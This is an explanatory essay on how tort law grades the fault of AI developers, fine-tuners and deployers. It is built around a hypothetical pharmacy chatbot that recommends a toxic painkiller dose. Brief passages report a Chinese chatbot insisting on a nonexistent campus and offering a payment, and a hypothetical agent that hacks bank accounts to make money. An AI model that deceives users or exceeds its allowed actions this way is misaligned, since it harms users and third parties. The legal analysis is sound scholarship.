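# Grading Developer Fault for Harms Caused by Deployed Frontier AI Models

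## The parties behind a frontier model and the basics of liability law

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When one of them contributes to an injury, the injured person can sue for compensation under tort law, the part of private law that covers wrongs other than breaches of contract. Several parties have usually shaped what the model did, and more than one may have been careless. A court then has to grade their fault, which means deciding how serious each party's carelessness was and how much of the loss each should bear.

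Courts have little experience grading fault for harms caused by AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists about a dozen American suits over harm from AI models, most filed since August 2025. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle five of these cases, and a settlement leaves no finding on who was at fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that California's suit against the OpenAI Foundation may test how far responsibility extends along the chain of companies. For now, lawyers assess degrees of fault in AI mostly by analogy to older rules.

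### From training to use

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its weights, a huge array of numbers, determine what it does. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with more or less random weights. A learning algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After training on much of the text on the internet, the model predicts text well, but that is all it does. The developer then trains it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by rewarding answers that score well, until it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

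Ramakrishnan contrasts this with traditional software, in which programmers deliberately specify each function. A claimant trying to prove fault will therefore rarely find the equivalent of a wrong line of code, and must look at how the developer chose its data, tested the model and built safeguards around it.

A fine-tuner is a firm that trains the model further on its own data. This changes the weights and therefore the model's behavior, sometimes in ways the fine-tuner did not intend. A deployer is the business that puts the model into service. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation), connects the model to records or other software, designs the interface and its warnings, and decides whether an employee checks the answers. The user types the request and chooses whether to act on the reply. One company may hold several of these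 roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act uses a different vocabulary, in which the company that trains a model is a "provider" of the model and the company that builds a system on it is a "provider" of the system.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is unevenly divided among these parties, none of whom has all of it. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Users know their own purposes best but may not have been told about the failures. Commercial secrecy explains some of these gaps. But some risks are unknown to everyone at first, because they arise only when components from different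 firms interact, and they are discovered once the product is already in use.

### Hosted access and downloadable weights

How much a developer can see and do after release depends mainly on who holds the model's weights. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through a website or an API (a channel through which other firms' software sends requests to the model). According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), hosting lets the developer monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, update safeguards, investigate abuse, revoke access and discontinue the model.

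A fine-tuner can work within this arrangement by supplying data to the developer's service, which produces an altered copy of the model. The developer can still shut that copy down. Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards of hosted release "decidedly imperfect", and a host knows less about how its model is used than the list suggests. For example, it can read a question about painkillers without knowing whether a pharmacist or a patient will act on the answer.

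Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and none of those controls applies to a downloaded copy. Anyone with modest technical skill can retrain it, strip out its safeguards and pass on the result without telling the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer cannot trace a misuse to its source, and that a fix reaches only the downstream firms that choose to install it. Three of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights, so critics of the practice are not the only ones who concede these limits. In intermediate arrangements, a developer gives the weights to a few trusted parties and everyone else gets hosted access.

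Whether a developer hosts its model or publishes the weights affects when it can be at fault. A developer that hosts its model can be careless at any time after release, by ignoring complaints or leaving a known flaw unfixed. If it publishes the weights instead, nearly all its opportunities to take care come before publication. After that, the deployer running its own copy is often the only party able to notice problems.

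### A medicines assistant gives a wrong dose

The following hypothetical case involves all four parties. A developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it over the internet. A fine-tuner buys access and trains a copy on pharmacy conversations so that it answers customers' questions better. The training also makes the copy less likely to refuse, so it gives a definite answer where the original would have declined and sent the customer to a pharmacist. A pharmacy chain deploys the copy in its app as a medicines assistant, with an on-screen warning that answers may be wrong and that customers should check any dose with a pharmacist. A customer asks about a painkiller, ignores the warning, takes the excessive dose the assistant recommends, and suffers lasting liver damage. Medical bills, lost earnings and other losses come to $1,000,000.

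A pharmacy chatbot that recommends a wrong dose is a realistic example. Loblaw, a Canadian retailer with a large pharmacy business, launched a health chatbot in September 2026 and counted more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 everyday questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that broke the dosing rules. One model approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen at once, twice a day, because it checked only the daily maximum and missed the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose. Five of the eight were small downloadable models far from the frontier, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current systems, though a pharmacy chain trying to save money might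 well pick a small model.

The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, after being trained on medical questions with no harmful intent, complied with between 33% and 38% of the harmful requests in three safety tests. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts by giving them harmful instructions in a simulated patient room. Seven of the medical versions did better than their counterparts, and the average changed little. Medical training can evidently weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards, and a fine-tuner will not know which until it tests the model.

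### What the customer must prove

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The customer has to prove four things against each party sued: that it owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

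In the United States, a negligence claim for bodily injury seldom fails for lack of a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not they have a contract with it. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional injury. If an AI sales assistant had only cheated the customer out of money, a negligence claim against its developer could fail at this first step.

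English judges may ask more of a claimant who sues the developer. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that does not bind any court, in July 2026 for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers with government backing. According to the summary in *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks it unlikely that the developer of a general-purpose model owes a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The maker of a narrow tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that its professional users would struggle to detect. The pharmacy case would therefore depend largely on whether the developer could foresee that its model would be used to build a medicines assistant. It would find that hard to deny if its own service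 had processed the fine-tuner's pharmacy conversations.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law requires. The customer might argue that the developer tested too little, that the fine-tuner never checked the model's refusals after training, or that the pharmacy chain relied on a one-line warning when it could have had a pharmacist review the answers.

Causation first requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. More than one breach can meet this test. Suppose a check by the fine-tuner would have exposed the weakened refusals, and a dose limit in the pharmacy's software would have blocked the answer. Each omission is then a cause of the injury, and neither firm can avoid liability by blaming the other. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, which liver damage from a painkiller overdose plainly is.

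All this can be hard to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, especially since companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. The UK taskforce expects English courts to fill some gaps in the evidence by drawing inferences where the defendant caused the uncertainty by failing to keep records.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution, so breach is not at issue. Common-law courts apply this rule in only a few settings, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe the courts as hesitant to add more.

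Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. A claim mainly concerns the condition of the product rather than the conduct of its makers, although van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American product liability mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence. Whether product liability covers an AI model depends on the jurisdiction. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The 1987 English statute generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software.

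### Two legal traditions

Tort law in England and the United States is part of the common law, which grew largely out of court decisions. Judges decide new cases by reasoning from earlier ones, and legislatures can change the law when they dislike the result. Each American state has its own tort law. American juries commonly decide whether a defendant was careless, whereas in England a judge decides nearly all such claims alone.

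The civil-law countries of continental Europe, Latin America and much of Asia start from a written code, which judges interpret and apply. Under the French Civil Code's general rule, anyone whose fault causes damage to another must compensate them, with no separate test for whether a duty was owed. The German code lists protected interests, including life, body, health and property, and imposes liability on anyone who unlawfully injures one of them, intentionally or carelessly. EU legislation adds common rules for the member states, including rules on product liability.

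For an injury like the customer's, these starting points are more similar than they seem. The law firm Laytons' guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Legal Liability* notes that France and Germany, like the United Kingdom, attach liability to conduct that falls short of a required standard. Liver damage is bodily harm in all three countries. The traditions differ more in who sets the standard, how they set it, and what happens when several parties fall short of it.

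### How bad, and how much

Grading fault involves two separate judgments. The first is whether a party was merely careless, grossly negligent, reckless, or meant to do harm. The second is what percentage of the $1,000,000 the party should bear. The UK taskforce links the two when it discusses claimants who were themselves at fault. It says, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, that the reduction in their damages depends on both how great their fault was and how much it contributed to the harm.

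The seriousness of a party's fault does not determine how much it contributed to the injury. Suppose the developer skipped its safety tests to meet a launch date. That is a serious fault, but it may have contributed little to this injury if the fine-tuner's training would have undone any safeguard the tests had prompted. Suppose also that a pharmacy employee left a dose limit switched off in a moment of inattention. That lapse is slight, but without it the customer would not have been harmed.

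Contracts between developers and their business customers often deal with liability, so the firms may have already agreed who pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such terms divide the loss between the companies but don't allocate it to the person harmed. A fair percentage split of fault also does little for the harmed customer if the fine-tuner is bankrupt, unless the law lets the customer collect the whole award from another wrongdoer (joint and several liability).

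The customer's conduct needs grading too. Ignoring the warning was careless, but how careless depends on how prominent the warning was and whether it had also appeared above every harmless answer the assistant gave before.

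## What counts as careless development

To decide whether the developer in the pharmacy case was careless, a court must first determine how much care the law required of it. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) stresses that the standard is objective, so a hobbyist and a paid expert who build the same kind of model face the same expectation. Neither can plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but the law doesn't expect them to have adopted cutting-edge research that hardly anyone uses in practice. Most disputes will concern techniques that fall between these two extremes.

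### The Hand formula

The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss if the harm occurs (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

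Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the right-hand side should count only the loss that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a developer's model handles 20 million conversations about medicines a year, and one in five million leads to an injury costing $1 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year. A filter that checks every recommended dose against published limits would prevent three quarters of the injuries, saving $3 million a year. It would cost $400,000 a year, including the cost of blocking some correct answers. A developer that omits the filter is negligent because the filter costs less than the harm it would prevent. The developer would not be negligent for failing to also have a pharmacist review every conversation at $2 each, because that would cost $40 million a year and prevent at most the remaining $1 million of harm.

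Some of the burden falls on people other than the developer. A model that refuses all questions about doses can't help a parent who needs to know how much medicine to give a feverish child at night. Ramakrishnan considers it an advantage of negligence that courts can consider such losses. His example is computer code that most users want for harmless purposes but that one user might turn against a third party. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would have a strong incentive to withhold the code from everyone.

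The numbers are hard to find. If only one medicines conversation in 500 million led to an injury, the filter would prevent $30,000 of harm a year and the developer could leave it out. Nobody knows that rate for a new model, and the court must use the risk the developer should have recognized at the time, which may look much smaller than it does after an injury. Juries seldom see a calculation like this one. The formula mostly helps lawyers and judges identify what they disagree about.

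### Industry custom, safety frameworks and statutes

Comparing the developer with its competitors is often easier. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If every other large developer ran a dose filter, this one would need a good reason for not having one.

Following industry custom is a weaker defense, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radio receivers, although the industry had no general custom of doing so. Choi applies the same rule to AI.

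He is less sure that AI developers have a settled custom to follow. Software engineers have argued for decades about what reasonable development looks like, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. The AI industry might do better, since it has few commercial developers and they use similar methods. But early attempts at standards have been vague. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists principles such as safety and fairness, leaves the thresholds to human judgment, and says that experts do not agree on how to measure them.

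Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers as they judge doctors and lawyers, by the established practices of the profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough to meet the standard. Experts would have to testify about what the custom is, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. One difficulty is that a handful of competing companies would set the custom for frontier models, whereas medical custom comes from a very large number of practitioners. Each company would save money if the custom stayed undemanding.

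Another way to assess a developer's care is to compare its conduct with its own safety framework, the document that states which dangers the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. A claimant can use the framework to show that the developer knew about a risk and considered a particular precaution practical enough to promise. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not let them define the standard of care. If they did, companies that promised more would face a stricter test, and their lawyers would advise them to promise less.

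Ramakrishnan would give more weight to promises made to governments. Many developers have voluntarily committed to guard against seriously harmful model behavior, and he thinks it plausible that these commitments should prevent them from denying a duty to do so. This could matter most where the injury is purely financial or emotional and the ordinary duty of care does not apply. He admits that the argument stretches existing doctrine, because victims will rarely be able to show that they relied on the promise.

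Statutes can provide a firmer standard. If a defendant broke a statute designed to protect people like the claimant from this kind of harm, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. American lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to adopt written safety protocols, so a developer that ignored its protocol could have broken the law as well as its own commitment. But both statutes address catastrophes, such as a model carrying out a major cyberattack, and would do little for one customer with liver damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts typically regard compliance with a statute as necessary but not sufficient, so compliance doesn't usually protect the developer.

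### German and French counterparts

German courts have developed duties to keep sources of danger safe, based on section 823 of the Civil Code. Anyone who creates or maintains such a source must take the precautions that a prudent person would consider adequate to protect others. They don't have to rule out every risk, but more serious dangers require greater precautions. The code defines negligence by the care that the situation requires, so an industry's usual practice isn't decisive. The second paragraph of section 823, which resembles negligence per se, imposes liability for culpably breaking a law intended to protect others.

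German law also eases the claimant's burden of proof. In a 1968 case about contaminated chicken vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice held that once the claimant has shown that a defective product caused the harm, the manufacturer must show that it was not at fault. It is unsettled whether the same rule would cover a model that a customer uses over the internet.

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code does not define fault, and judges ask how a reasonable person would have acted in the same circumstances. They generally treat the breach of a statutory duty as a fault in itself, whether or not the legislature meant to protect the particular victim. A claimant might therefore rely on a safety statute aimed at much larger dangers than the harm they suffered, provided the breach caused that harm.

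### The Hangzhou chatbot case

A court in China, another civil-law country, has issued one of the most detailed rulings on a chatbot developer's standard of care. On June 29, 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the claim was wrong. It admitted the error only after Liang supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the model and ran the chatbot. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

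The judges first held that the offer did not bind the company, because an AI system isn't a legal person and nothing suggested that the company meant to make it. They then chose ordinary fault liability over strict product liability. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports four reasons for that choice: a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which to check its quality, the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous, the provider cannot adequately foresee or control each answer, and strict liability might overburden the industry.

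Under the fault standard, the company owed three kinds of care. It had to screen strictly for content the law prohibits. It had to warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, with more pointed warnings where important interests were at stake. It also had to use the industry's common technical measures for improving accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model consults retrieved documents before answering. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented that the first duty concerns results, so a prohibited output is enough to establish fault. The duty of accuracy requires only reasonable efforts. The company had displayed its warnings and used retrieval, and the court found no fault.

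The court relied heavily on industry custom in that decision, but it would not hold every service to the same standard. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains that general services need only match the market average in reliability, while services in health care, counseling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. Those higher requirements would presumably apply to a medicines assistant. Liang had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false answer had affected the application, so the case is a poor guide to how the court would treat a bodily injury.

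In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions that made fault the default basis for liability in AI torts nationwide, unless existing law provides otherwise. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, notes that the opinions create no new law but carry considerable practical authority. Under the opinions, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how great the risks were, and how far each party could foresee and control them. Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) adds that judges should also consider whether preventing the harm was technically possible, and that physical products such as self-driving cars remain under product liability.

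Developers can lose under fault liability. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions another Chinese case, in which the court held the provider liable after an AI invented criminal charges. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false public statement that a German association received government funding. Those cases concerned reputation, whereas Liang complained only of a missed opportunity and some wasted effort. The Hangzhou court held that causing such financial loss is unlawful only if the provider breached a duty of care.

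### Behavior that nobody predicted

Developers have a serious argument that some model behavior falls outside negligence. Negligence covers only foreseeable risks, and nobody can list in advance everything a model might do. If no reasonable developer would have anticipated a behavior, then the probability of harm, P in Hand's formula, was close to zero on what anyone knew at the time, and the formula would not have required any precaution against it. Holding the developer liable anyway would amount to strict liability.

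Choi replies that the developer needs to foresee only the general nature of the harm, not the precise way it comes about. If a system is so unpredictable, releasing it without proper controls may itself be careless. He finds the developer's argument stronger when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, but it was arguably foreseeable.

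Choi's answer works well for the painkiller case. The developer may never have imagined that its model would overlook the limit on a single dose, but it knew that models give wrong medical answers. But almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. Every developer knows that models sometimes do harmful things, and if that knowledge were enough, the test would not separate careful developers from careless ones.

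In *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2026) seeks a middle position on foreseeability in Chinese criminal law, requiring more than a vague sense of unease but less than foresight of a specific event. A developer that can foresee danger in this sense must gather information about it and design in controls that are reasonable given the technology available at the time. A civil court applying this standard would focus on how the developer prepared for surprises rather than whether it predicted the behavior, and would usually have evidence about those preparations, such as limits on what the model could do without human approval.

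California has barred one version of the unpredictability argument. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for false information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. Nobody appears to have tried the defense in California, and the committee doubted that it would have succeeded.

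TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, the developer's diligence and user error, and could therefore create strict liability. The committee answered that the bill does not change the basis for liability. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the enacted statute expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

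A developer may no longer argue that the model acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the model did. Courts will have to distinguish these arguments carefully, because a competent lawyer can often recast the first as the second. AB 316 will probably matter most when a defendant argues that its model was an independent actor whose conduct broke the chain of causation, an argument that Choi already considered unpersuasive. AB 316 doesn't specify how much foresight a court should expect of a developer, or how to divide the blame between a developer and a fine-tuner when neither may argue that the model acted on its own.

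### Malfunctions as evidence of carelessness

Even when a developer was careless, proving it can be expensive. The developer holds the records of training and testing, and few outsiders can interpret them. Ramakrishnan observes that many independent experts used to work for the frontier companies and may still own shares in them, while outside evaluators depend on those companies for access to the models. He expects the victims of egregious behavior to find enough evidence eventually. But the cost reduces what they can obtain in a settlement and may discourage them from suing.

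He proposes that courts accept a clear malfunction in place of that evidence. If the claimant showed that the model plainly malfunctioned and that this caused the injury, the case would go to the jury. The jury could find that the developer breached its duty without expert testimony or further proof, but it could also find that the developer had been careful enough. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

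The proposal extends the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a jury may infer carelessness from a kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Many American states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. The proposal's aggressive version resembles what German courts have required of manufacturers since the vaccine case.

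Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behavior that would be a serious legal wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it. The second covers behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that endorses a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, after which the user kills her. Lawsuits against OpenAI make similar allegations.

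The wrong painkiller dose is a less clear fit. A pharmacist who gave the same advice by mistake would not have committed an intentional tort or, in most cases, a crime. The second definition seems to fit better, because people expect a pharmacy's assistant not to recommend a toxic dose, though the on-screen warning weakens that expectation. We also can't tell from the malfunction alone whether the developer or the fine-tuner was careless.

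Scale is a further problem because a model that answers hundreds of millions of questions will give some terrible answers even if its developer has taken every precaution that Hand's formula requires. One bad answer is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a surgical sponge left inside a patient. Limiting the doctrine to egregious behavior helps, since a careful developer should have made such behavior very rare. But the jury would still need to know how rare it was, and usually only the developer has the figures.

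### Ball's objections to negligence suits

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that negligence lawsuits are a good way to govern AI. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that lawyers have struggled to sue software developers for negligence because their standard of care is hard to define. The same problem arises with AI developers. Published safety frameworks and the California and New York statutes now partly define their standard of care, but mainly for catastrophic risks.

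Ball also fears that any limits on liability will erode. Judges, juries and scholars built much of American product liability without a vote by any legislature, and he expects a carefully limited negligence rule to expand in the same way. The malfunction doctrine might worry him because it would let some claims reach a jury with less proof. But Choi notes that courts have also moved in the other direction, retreating from strict liability toward rules based on reasonableness. Influential guidance for judges made this change for design defects in 1998, according to a correction at the start of Ball's own essay.

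He also objects that tort cases have "casino dynamics", in which a lucky few win large sums, and that many states cap damages anyway. He thinks liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. Ramakrishnan shares the concern about catastrophes, adding that a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, and wants regulation alongside tort law.

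One of Ball's alternatives is a safe harbor. Companies or a standards body would write down best practices, and a developer that followed them would be effectively protected from suits. A developer that preferred its own methods could still sell its model, but without that protection if it were sued. This would make the standard of care much clearer, but a developer could be excused for following industry custom even when the whole industry was lagging.

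More ambitiously, Ball imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with compensation agreed in advance in return for protection from tort claims. A florist would get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. That could work between a developer and a pharmacy chain, since both can read the terms and refuse them. It is harder to see what it offers a stranger who never agreed to the contract and is injured by the system. Ball says that the contracts could provide for third parties and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Someone would then have to decide in advance what third parties should receive and whether they must prove carelessness.

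## Degrees of fault, from slight carelessness to intent

A developer that falls below the standard of care may have made a small slip, or it may have known that people would probably get hurt and released the model anyway. In most countries it owes the injured customer the same compensation either way. But the grade of fault can determine whether a jury may punish the developer, whether a contract term protects it, and how a regulator treats it. Some American bills would excuse developers from paying any compensation unless their fault was serious.

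### Four grades of fault

The grades of fault differ in how far the conduct departed from due care and in what the party knew about the danger. Ordinary negligence doesn't require awareness of the danger, so a developer that never thought about dosing errors is negligent if a reasonable developer would have thought about them.

Gross negligence is a much larger departure from ordinary care. Choi, writing in Lawfare, describes it as a failure to use even slight care. American states differ on whether it also requires awareness of the danger. California requires only an extreme departure from ordinary care, while Texas also requires proof that the defendant actually knew of an extreme risk. English judges have long doubted the concept, and one said in 1843 that gross negligence was just negligence with a "vituperative epithet". But commercial contracts use the term so often that courts have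 had to give it a meaning.

Recklessness depends mainly on awareness. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of tort law carry great weight with judges, calls people reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so small compared with the danger that the omission shows indifference. In Hand's terms, the developer knows that B is far below P × L.

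A party intends a harm if it wants to cause it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. The second test is awkward to apply to a company with millions of users. Without the dose filter, the model in the Hand formula example would injure about four people a year, and a developer that had seen the figures could be almost sure of it. Under the Institute's commentary, this would not count as intent, because the certainty has to concern a particular person or a small group in one place. Without that limit, every carmaker would count as intending the road deaths it can predict.

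German law recognizes only intent and negligence, with no separate category for recklessness. A person who foresees possible harm and accepts it acts with intent. Someone who sees the same risk but trusts that nothing will happen is negligent, perhaps grossly so. A developer that an American jury would call reckless could fall into either category, and its managers' emails might be the deciding evidence. Writing "we can live with a few overdoses" suggests that a manager accepted the harm, whereas writing "the pharmacies will catch these" suggests that the manager wrongly trusted others to prevent it.

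### One release decision, five ways

Suppose the flaw in the medicines assistant was already in the developer's model before the fine-tuner trained it. The model sometimes approves twice the single-dose limit of acetaminophen. The customer suffers the same $1,000,000 injury however the developer came to release the model.

In the first case, the developer ran every test its careful competitors run. The flaw appears only when a customer mixes two languages in one question, and nobody in the industry had thought to test for that. The developer was probably not negligent at all, and the customer will have to seek compensation from the fine-tuner or the pharmacy chain.

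If the developer instead skipped a dosing test that all its competitors run, because the launch was two days away, it was negligent. The test would have cost $20,000 and exposed the flaw. A court might call it gross negligence if the developer ran no medical tests while advertising the model to hospitals and pharmacies.

The grade rises again if the team ran the test and the model failed it. Suppose a safety engineer recommended a delay and an executive overruled the engineer to keep the launch date. The company knew of the danger, and a cheap dose filter would have removed most of it, so a jury could well find recklessness. But if the executive relied on good evidence that the test was faulty, or on a firm requirement that every pharmacy install its own dose filter, the decision might be only ordinary negligence or even justified.

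Hiding the failed test from the pharmacy chain makes the developer's position worse. If the developer told the chain that the model had passed, it deliberately deceived its customer and deprived the chain of a reason to add a dose limit. The developer was still only reckless about the liver damage, and a court would assess that recklessness separately from the intentional deception.

Intentional harm is the least likely case. A company gains little by harming its customers' customers, so the culprit would realistically be an employee who secretly trains the model to recommend overdoses. The employee would be liable for an intentional tort. Whether the company is also liable depends on how closely the sabotage was connected to the employee's job, and on whether the company was careless in letting one person alter the model unchecked.

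### What the codes kept of the Roman grades

Roman jurists graded carelessness. In the early third century, Ulpian described gross fault (*culpa lata*) as failing to understand what everyone understands, and Roman law often treated it like intent. Slight fault (*culpa levis*) meant taking less care than a good head of household would, a forerunner of the modern reasonable person standard. The slightest fault (*culpa levissima*) meant missing a precaution that only an exceptionally careful person would take.

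Medieval scholars arranged these ideas into a scale and used it mainly for contracts. People who stored a friend's goods for free were liable only for gross fault, while borrowers, who alone benefited from the loan, were liable for even the slightest fault.

Chile's Civil Code still defines all three grades and assigns them according to who benefits from the contract. The French code of 1804 abandoned the scale, and any negligence is enough for tort liability in France. But gross fault survives in French contract law, where it removes the rule that limits damages to losses the parties could foresee when they signed.

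The German code mentions gross negligence only in particular provisions. Under one of them, a person who gives something away is liable to the recipient only for intent and gross negligence. German scholars often treat the free distribution of open-source software as a gift, so a developer that publishes its model's weights might invoke this rule if sued by a firm that downloaded them. The rule would be a much weaker defense against a claim by an injured stranger, who received no gift.

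Modern tort law makes little use of *culpa levissima*, the failure to be as careful as the most careful person imaginable. Applied to developers, this standard would come close to strict liability, and would probably make even a developer that ran every customary test liable for missing an obscure flaw.

### Punitive damages

Most American states let juries award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. Ordinary negligence is not enough. In California, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety.

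If the defendant is a company, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, authorized it or approved it afterwards. The executive who overruled the failed dosing test would probably qualify. If a junior product manager had hidden the result from senior staff, the company might owe only the $1,000,000 in compensation. In either case, the failed test is the claimant's best evidence, which gives developers a reason not to look for flaws.

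The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, which suggests a ceiling of about $9 million for the customer's injury. Many states set lower caps, and Nebraska bars punitive damages altogether. A frontier developer could easily absorb one such award, but hundreds of awards to customers with the same injury would be much harder to absorb.

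English courts call punitive damages exemplary damages and rarely grant them. One of the few grounds they accept is a defendant's calculation that its profit from the wrong would exceed any compensation, which might apply to a developer that released a failing model for that reason. Germany has no punitive damages, and its Federal Court of Justice refused in 1992 to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. But German judges may consider how serious the fault was when they set damages for pain and suffering.

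### When slight fault reduces compensation

In a few countries, the degree of fault can change the amount of compensation. Article 43 of the Swiss Code of Obligations requires courts to consider the circumstances and the degree of fault when setting compensation. The victim's actual loss is still the maximum, so courts can use the article only to reduce compensation. A Swiss court could order the developer that skipped a test in a momentary lapse to pay less than the full $1,000,000.

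Under Article 944 of Brazil's Civil Code, compensation depends on the extent of the damage, but a judge may reduce it to a fair amount if the damage is excessively disproportionate to the gravity of the fault. This provision could become important for AI, because a small mistake in one model can affect millions of people before anyone notices it.

Germany, France, England and the United States all require full compensation for proven losses, whatever the degree of fault. The customer's medical bills are the same whether the developer was forgetful or ruthless, and reducing compensation would leave the customer to pay part of them. Such a reduction makes most sense for an individual who faces ruin over a moment's inattention. It is hard to see why a large, insured company should benefit from it at the expense of someone with liver damage.

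### Contract terms and fines

Developers commonly try to exclude or limit their liability in contracts with business customers, but those terms can be unenforceable if the developer's fault is serious enough. Suppose the developer's contract with the pharmacy chain excludes all liability for wrong answers. New York courts will generally enforce such a clause between businesses if the developer was merely negligent, but not if it was grossly negligent. Swiss law voids advance exclusions of liability for gross negligence or intent. In Germany, nobody can exclude liability for their own intent in advance, and standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence either.

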